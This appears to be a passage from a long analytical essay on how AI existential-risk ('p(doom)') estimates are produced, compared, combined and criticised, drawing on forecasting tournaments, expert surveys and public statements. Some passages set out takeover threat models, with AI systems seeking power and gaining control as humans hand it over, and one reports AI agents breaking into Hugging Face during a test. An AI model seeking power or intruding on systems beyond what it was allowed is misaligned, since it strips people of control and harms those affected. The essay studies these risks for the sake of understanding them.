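| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5%, later over 10% | above 77% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that powerful systems would arrive and be hard to make safe. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. But they were far more confident that people would keep the damage under control, and their probabilities for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They differed most on whether a trillion-dollar disaster would go on to disempower everyone.

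Their 40% for the last premise is partly a moral judgement. Someone may believe that humans will permanently lose power to AI and still think the future could be good. Replacing that 40% with Carlsmith's 95% only raises their product from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the disagreement is about what will happen.

When asked directly for the chance that all six premises are true, the superforecasters said 1%, about five times the product of their separate answers. We would expect this gap if Soares's objection is right, but it isn't clear evidence for the objection. These figures are medians, and the product of the medians need not match the median direct answer, since the middle answer to each question may come from a different person. On another set of questions, the group gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070.

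Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little. He hadn't found the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that if higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less worried.

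### Takeover, physical means and motives

Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, describe a scenario in which people have fewer chances to intervene. They start from AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people, and expect it to take over the important decisions for two reasons. Firms and governments that keep slow human decision-makers would lose to rivals that don't, so people would hand over control voluntarily. The AI systems would also tend to seek power and resources themselves, because these are useful for almost any goal. Growiec and Prettner think such a takeover would be irreversible. Nobody could correct the systems' goals afterwards, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether those goals were compatible with human flourishing at the time of the takeover. Misaligned AI might cause extinction immediately or much later.

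This leaves out most of what the superforecasters relied on. They expected people to contain a system that had started to do harm, but in the economists' account, people might give up control while everything still seemed to be going well. The economists then use their scenarios to consider how much risk the economic benefits could justify.

In a 2025 study, RAND, an American policy research institute, examined how AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. According to International Business Times' *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*, RAND concluded that the threat would develop slowly enough for people to respond, and that an AI system would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and the ability to keep running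 without human maintenance. RAND did not put a probability on any of this.

The study is a reason to lower an estimate of extinction risk, but a much weaker reason to doubt disempowerment. Soares would also dispute the first capability on the list, because he doesn't expect AI to set out to kill people. He expects it to treat them as obstacles, or to rebuild the planet for its own purposes until humans can no longer live there.

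In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025. Gowers's main argument then was that AI would need to want things before it could want to kill us, and that it wasn't at all clear it would want anything. By October 2026 he had come to see his earlier arguments against the risk as the kind that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. He writes that people who dismiss the danger on those grounds need an answer to those replies.

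One reply is that a system can pursue a goal without desires or feelings. A chess program plans several moves ahead and blocks its opponent's threats without caring about winning. Carlsmith's first premise requires only that kind of planning and an understanding of how power works in the real world.

Gowers doesn't offer a p(doom) and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He does use a probability to explain why mathematicians should work on the problem. If they could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, since over eight billion people are alive. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so he doesn't need to settle how large the risk is first.

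### What the best-known voices say

Most p(doom) estimates in the news come without a worked argument, and several of the best-known people in the debate don't give a number.

| Person | Statement | Outcome | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 2026 | existential catastrophe | none given | no number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
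| Yoshua Bengio | March 2026 | dangerous models that could evade human control | "on the horizon" | no number |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none given | 25% |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "very near term" | "meaningful risk" |
| Nate Soares | October 2026 | humans no longer exist | 10 years | more than 50% |
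| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2025 | everyone dies | after someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | no number, but near certainty |
| Roman Yampolskiy | reported in 2026 | existential catastrophe | none given | 99.99% |

LeCun rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire for power. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that humans want to dominate because evolution shaped them to survive and compete, and that machines have no such history. This would make Carlsmith's third premise unlikely. Carlsmith argues that a system could seek power without any such instinct, because power helps with nearly any plan.

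Hinton's latest statement is more alarming than his earlier one because it gives a similar percentage over a shorter period. He used to say 10% to 20% over a few decades. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he told the BBC's Newsnight that 10% within a single decade didn't seem unreasonable. If "a few decades" means 30 years, his old range averages 0.35% to 0.74% a year, and the new figure averages 1.05%. He probably didn't do this calculation, since he said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. He is cautious because people have never made anything smarter than themselves. He thinks such a system could do enormous harm just by talking to people, or could design biological viruses.

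Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, worries most about AI systems that act in the world as well as answer questions. He has compared the present course to playing Russian roulette with humanity. This was a figure of speech and shouldn't be quoted as an estimate of one in six.

Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover a dictatorship or a terrible war as well as extinction. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano, who gave numbers in 2023, now sees "meaningful risk" in the very near term. That phrase expresses urgency but could mean 2% or 30%.

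Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* reports that Soares, when asked whether humans might not be around in ten years, replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade". He hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years, which shows that he means what he says but doesn't make him more likely to be right.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional claim. They argue that AI won't stop improving at the human level, that a system won't end up with the goals its makers tried to train into it, and that engineers can't inspect a system's plans because they grow it from data instead of designing its parts. Someone could accept this argument and still have a low p(doom) if she expected governments to ban the technology in time.

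Yampolskiy's 99.99% depends heavily on the length of time it covers. He argues that nobody can guarantee control over a superintelligence forever, and that one failure could be enough. A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to about 10% over ten years and 99.996% over a thousand. Someone who estimates 10% for the next decade and someone who estimates 99.99% with no time limit might therefore agree on the annual risk.

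### The September 2026 warnings

The figure that reached the largest audience came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He gave it after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the company. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives".

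Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in what was at stake. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports his view that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

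Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the chance that all humans will die: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* also quotes his admission that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He thought the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track to find a plan.

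News reports soon dropped or changed the number's context. Some credited it to Coxon, whose warning that AI "could" kill everyone didn't include a probability. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left the ten-year period out of its headline. The summary at the top of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", although the article itself used the correct wording. "This decade" would end in 2030, a little over four years later. A 10% risk over that period averages about 2.4% a year, compared with about 1% a year over ten years.

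Readers could also easily mistake the figure for Anthropic's. The Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that Hubinger was giving a personal view. His 10% is about systems that don't exist yet, and he later said the risk from the models available at the time was low. Anthropic's August safety report had also judged the risk from misaligned models to be low, though with less confidence than before.

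Coxon was more hopeful about agreements between American AI companies. He thought "warning shots" made them more realistic, such as an incident in July when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. He still didn't think the world was on course to prevent a global race, which he said might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Five years earlier, Carlsmith and Soares had disagreed about how people would respond to warning shots. The Hugging Face break-in did far less than a trillion dollars of damage, so it can't settle how people would respond to a real disaster, but it does show that AI can cause a serious incident without causing a catastrophe.

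Other researchers gave figures in interviews with Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has argued against asking people for off-the-cuff numbers, put the risk at 10% or more. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British government's AI Security Institute, put it at about half. Like Hubinger, both have worked directly on the technology, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about five.

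### Whether the figures are marketing

Many people suspected that the warnings were a form of advertising, because they imply that a company's product is powerful enough to end the world. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the statements could reflect public relations or marketing pressures as AI companies prepare to go public. The Los Angeles Times attributes another version of the charge to cynics, who say big companies talk about danger to attract regulation that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

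These motives are real, and they justify some suspicion of a chief executive's statement. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, lists grabbing attention and building a reputation among the usual reasons for making predictions. His example is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who heavily advertised the forecasts that came true, although his method didn't work especially well.

Marketing is a poor explanation for what Coxon and Hubinger said, though. Coxon attacked two companies by name as he left one of them, and wrote that executives soften their language in public while people at the companies express fear in private. Hubinger told potential customers and investors that his employer has no plan for controlling the technology it hopes to build. Marketing also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell give similar figures. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Carlsmith published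 his 5% estimate while working at a foundation, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

People who run AI companies have an obvious reason to give low numbers, but people outside the companies can have interests too. Soares's institute, for example, depends on the idea that the danger is serious. Dismissing every estimate from someone with a financial interest would leave very few from either side.

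A more serious criticism is that sincere people may not know enough. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, published by the news site Talking Points Memo, compares AI researchers trading percentages to students talking late at night in a dormitory, and adds that most of these researchers know very little about the fields their disasters would come from. Someone who builds language models may know a lot about how fast they are improving but very little about how epidemics spread or how armies protect their weapons. Her opinion should therefore count for more on Carlsmith's first three premises than on the fourth and fifth, where the superforecasters disagreed with him most. Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but still finds Coxon's account of the companies plausible and disturbing.

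AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that people who give such figures don't intend to mislead, but objects that the figures aren't based on any validated model or method. The objection applies equally to Carlsmith's and Hubinger's estimates. However, a critic can replace Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment with 5% and see the total fall to 0.6%, which isn't possible with Hubinger's estimate because his post gave only the total.

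## Forecasting panels and superforecasters

Organisers of forecasting panels try to answer part of that objection by comparing members' forecasts with what happens, so that over time they learn who tends to be right. A survey like AI Impacts' collects one set of quick answers from whoever replies. Panel organisers choose the members, define each outcome precisely enough to check later whether it happened, and ask for written reasons. Members often see each other's reasons and revise their figures.

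Nobody can score a forecast of extinction this way. The hope is that people who do well on questions that can be scored will also do better than others on questions that can't, but so far the evidence for that is weak.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the organisers rewarded participants both for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and teams competing for cash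 would converge on good figures.

It is difficult to reward forecasters for accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think hard about such questions now. But if skilled forecasters share a mistake, a forecaster who makes the same mistake will get the best score.

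| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The figures for all causes come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, as Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute.

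The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion hardly reduced the disagreement. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how high other people's long-run estimates would be. Perhaps people make more extreme forecasts when nobody will be able to check them. But someone who thinks the danger begins only once AI surpasses people would also give low estimates for the near future and high ones for later, so the pattern doesn't show that the worried participants were reasoning badly.

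### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute then held a longer debate with fewer people: 11 who thought the risk from AI was very low, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were very worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other people in the effective altruism community had recommended the worried experts.

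*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that even these small changes weren't due to the arguments they had heard. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

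The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. A rich, populous world under the permanent control of AI would not count. The organisers also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The groups were still far apart, with a median of 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the worried group.

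The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

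The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The question covers much more than extinction, so the groups may still have disagreed about that risk, but the sceptics' figure shows that many of them were far from confident that AI would turn out well. They expected more time to notice and fix problems.

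Rosenberg and his colleagues also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

It's hard for any single test to do much better. A forecaster's present figure should already be the average of the figures she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% gives a 10% chance that METR will find these abilities, and would then raise her figure to 1%. Her figure if METR doesn't find them must be about 0.02%, since

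0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 0.02% ≈ 0.12%.

Even the alarming answer, which multiplies her estimate by eight, would leave her about 19 points below someone at 20%.

Some of the disagreement came from attitudes that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought they had little choice but to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain what would cause it. Another answered that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade good forecasters is a strong sign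 that it is wrong too.

The institute chose the sceptics because they disagreed so strongly with the worried group. Their estimate of 0.12% is lower than the 0.38% that the tournament's median superforecaster gave for extinction alone, and much lower than the 1% that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave for Carlsmith's scenario. Their refusal to change their estimate is therefore weaker evidence than the same refusal from superforecasters chosen at random.

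### Current estimates from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of superforecasters, the general public, and experts including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute uses it to learn what these groups believe about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panel members estimated how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe of the size used in the 2022 tournament, killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

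| By the end of | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress | Experts, no scenario | Superforecasters, no scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 2.4% |

The medians for the two scenarios come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Insider.gr, a Greek news site summarising a Bloomberg article, gives the medians without identifying their scenarios.

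These figures, including LEAP's 5% or 10%, are for AI killing a tenth of humanity, so they shouldn't be reported as p(doom) in the sense of extinction or disempowerment. A catastrophe of that size would kill more than 800 million people, far more than any war in history, but more than seven billion would survive and might recover. The question also leaves out any disempowerment that kills nobody. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance to an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 and 0.38% to extinction from AI, so they thought fewer than one in five such catastrophes would end in extinction.

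The experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. But the fivefold difference doesn't measure what slowing down would achieve, because forecasters may also have considered other features that a world with rapid progress might have, such as fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasts, because people who ask for them usually want to know what would cause what.

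Superforecasters are willing to predict harm from AI. Their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. They give lower risks of catastrophe than experts do, but not because they expect AGI later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the previous wave, assuming AGI arrives this century, their median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. They seem to think that accidents will be common but that people will stop them from growing into catastrophes. Good Judgment's superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith on the same point.

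Experts in the ninth wave also estimated the probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, that share fell to roughly 30%. Some who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If they counted any war or epidemic in which AI played some part, their estimates for AI would be higher than those of experts who counted only disasters that AI started.

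The panel answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and before the warnings from Anthropic researchers that September, so its estimates may be out of date.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. These estimates are much higher than LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, but they include less severe outcomes. According to *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary of the study, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. LEAP's threshold is more than 800 times higher in deaths, and no financial loss could meet it.

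LEAP's tenth wave asked about benefits under the same scenarios, and the experts who give a 10% chance of mass death under rapid progress also expect it to bring large gains in health and wealth. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. With rapid progress, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 instead of 85, and rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050, more than twice their recent rate. Forecasters expect almost no change in life satisfaction, whatever the speed of progress.

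### What the track records show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups had expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored much higher than both groups had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. LEAP's members may be making the same mistake, since the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* suggests that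 the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These forecasters underestimated AI progress, so they probably underestimated the danger to some extent too. A LEAP expert who becomes convinced that progress will be rapid should raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 from about 5% towards about 10%. But superforecasters are less worried mainly because they expect people to contain the damage, and a model's mathematics score is weak evidence of whether people will succeed. The superforecasters' median estimate for an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 was 2.13% in 2022 and 2.4% in 2026, although AI improved much faster than they expected in between. The two panels didn't have the same members, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the pace of progress has little effect on superforecasters' estimates.

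Superforecasters earned their reputation over periods much shorter than the roughly 27,000 days until 2100. A 2015 study found that they could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mainly by language models under human direction, concludes that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check whether anyone's probabilities are reliable.

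Waiting won't help much either. Suppose someone in 2026 thinks it equally likely that the worried group is right, with a 25% risk by 2100, and that the sceptics are right, with 0.12%. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, the sceptics' view predicted this with 99.88% confidence and the worried view with 75%. Her confidence in the sceptics should then be

0.9988 / (0.9988 + 0.75) ≈ 57%.

Seventy-four years of survival would move her only from 50% to 57%. She would learn more from events along the way, such as whether companies manage to contain dangerous systems, but only if both sides agreed beforehand on what those events would mean.

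### Why markets can't price extinction

Prediction markets are the usual alternative to panels. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability, since people who think the price is wrong can profit by trading. Like private bets, these markets don't work for extinction because no one would be alive to collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out would therefore trade near zero even if every trader expected extinction.

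Reversing the contract so that it pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives doesn't help, because it would pay out in every future where anyone can be paid, which makes it an ordinary bond. At 4% interest it would cost about 5.5 cents today, and reading that price as the probability of survival would make extinction seem almost certain. Investors who feared extinction might pay less for long-term bonds, but inflation, government borrowing and expected economic growth also affect the price, and nobody can tell how much of it, if any, comes from fear of AI.

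Two people can bet on extinction, even though nobody could collect afterwards, if the sceptic pays first. He might give the pessimist $100 now in return for $200 in ten years if people are still around. Ignoring interest, the pessimist expects to gain if she puts the probability of extinction in that time above 50%. But $100 borrowed from a bank at about 7% a year also becomes a $200 debt after ten years, so if she can borrow at that rate, the bet is no better for her than a loan. The sceptic also has to trust her to save for the repayment even though she expects the world to end.

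Markets can price events that traders would survive, such as a government blocking the release of an AI model. LEAP's median expert thought this was as likely as not to happen by 2030. Turning such a price into a probability of extinction would still require a theory of how the event relates to extinction, and sceptics and worried experts disagree about that relationship.

### Why 241 language models are weak evidence

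In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a median of 10% and a mean of 10.2%. Nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers' answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 70%.

This agreement is a reason to trust the models less. They learned from much of the same text, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar. If each model's error has a correlation of 0.8 with every other model's, averaging all 241 is about as informative as asking 1.25 independent sources:

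241 / (1 + 240 × 0.8) ≈ 1.25.

The 0.8 is only an illustration, since Kauk didn't measure this correlation, but any high value leads to a similar result.

More expensive models gave higher risk estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Price is a rough guide to ability, so this could mean that more capable models estimate the risk more accurately. But they might also have memorized the published figures better, or their developers might have trained them differently. Giving models more time to reason barely changed their best estimate, though it raised the top of their plausible range. Kauk suggests checking whether the answers stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data, which would be a much better test than asking more models.

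AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting. One won the Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting competition, in September 2026. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the difference was not statistically significant. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse than the best ten, so adding more forecasters doesn't necessarily help. Kauk's models had no web access and answered from a single prompt, whereas the competition winners are usually specialised systems that read the news and gather data before answering. Even the specialised systems have shown their accuracy only on questions that resolve within months, so they have no more of a track record on extinction than the superforecasters do.

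## Combining conflicting estimates, and whether they can guide policy

A government has to combine conflicting estimates of extinction risk, or find a way to decide without them, because nobody has a track record that would identify the best forecaster. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and another quarter were at or above 25%. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, asked what a non-expert is supposed to do with those results when the field can't agree on anything.

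### Three ways to average five experts

Suppose five experts put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 90%. The table shows the result of combining these estimates under three common rules, and how each result changes if one expert's estimate becomes more extreme.

| Rule | Result | If the lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | If the highest answer rises to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
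| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 25.2% | 25.2% | 27.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.4% | 2.0% | 11.5% |

The geometric mean of odds takes a few steps. Each probability *p* becomes odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so 90% becomes 9 and 10% becomes 0.111. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives

(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.111 × 0.333 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.080,

and turning that back into a probability gives 0.080/1.080, or about 7.4%.

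The arithmetic mean of the probabilities makes sense if one of the experts is right and you have no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum essay, defends it on those grounds. The essay also shows that the geometric mean of the odds can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the other two. Exactly one outcome must happen, but the geometric mean gives each outcome 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%.

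The geometric rule makes more sense if extreme answers usually come from people with strong evidence. An expert who says 0.0001% is claiming to know a lot more than one who says 0.1%, but replacing one answer with the other barely changes the mean. Readers of the essay pointed out that on ordinary yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting site, both the geometric rule and the median have consistently been more accurate than the mean. Using the median means assuming that the middle of the group is sensible and that it doesn't matter how far the other estimates are from it.

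None of these rules distinguishes a crank from the one person who has done the research. A reader of the essay imagined nine people who give a lottery ticket a 1-in-100-million chance of winning and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make lottery tickets a very good investment. Another reader imagined the same ten answers to the question of whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the coronavirus, so only the tenth answer is worth using.

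Sometimes the right combined estimate lies outside the range of the experts' estimates. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, collect separate evidence and both come down to 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by three to one. Together, their evidence favours "no" by nine to one, so the combined estimate should be 10%. This probably doesn't apply much to AI risk, because the experts have mostly read the same arguments.

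The choice of rule for combining estimates matters most when someone uses the result to calculate an expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the five experts' estimates imply 8 million, 80 million, 800 million, 2 billion and 7.2 billion expected deaths. The average is about 2 billion, and 71% of it comes from the expert who said 90%. If the two least worried experts both changed their estimates to zero, the average would fall by less than 1%.

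That is reasonable if she has a one-in-five chance of being right. If you give her only a 1% chance and split the rest equally among the others, your probability falls from 25.2% to 9.8%. So the argument over averaging rules is largely about how much to trust the most worried people, which you can't work out with a formula.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that combining estimates is pointless because combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. She is right that averaging adds no evidence, but whether the original estimates are baseless is a separate question.

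### The case against using the numbers in policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument against using p(doom) estimates to guide policy. They reissued the essay in October 2026, when p(doom) was widely covered in the news, because they thought the latest estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, nobody would take the number seriously without asking for the evidence. They think people have forgotten to ask for evidence when the forecast is about AI.

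They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and they argue that all three fail here.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which is still accurate enough for insurance. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

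Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but scientists can estimate the risk with a causal model. They work out how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on what governments do about them, and nobody has a tested model of either. Some researchers have tried to predict when AGI will arrive by estimating how much computation a human brain does, but even if they are right, their estimates don't show whether people will keep control.

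The remaining basis for an estimate is subjective judgement, meaning a forecaster's own sense of the odds. In the 2022 tournament, after months of trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI cooling the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally killing everyone.

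Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's good record on other questions can't make up for weak reasons behind an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and one always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two will differ on only about one forecast in a hundred, and even that will hardly change their scores. By Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. A forecaster could therefore give a one-in-a-million disaster a 1% chance, overestimating it ten-thousandfold, and still keep an excellent record.

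This argument works only if the questions mix rare events with common ones. If the second forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated, extremely unlikely events, she should expect about three of them to happen. If her figures were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore show that her estimates are too high. The main difficulty is that nobody has a few hundred small events that resemble losing control of a superintelligence, which is the same problem as with past frequencies.

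Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. Besides the selection bias in who works on AI, they note that a high p(doom) can signal commitment in AI safety circles. They admit there are reasons for underestimation too, but leave them out because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for a policy debate, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

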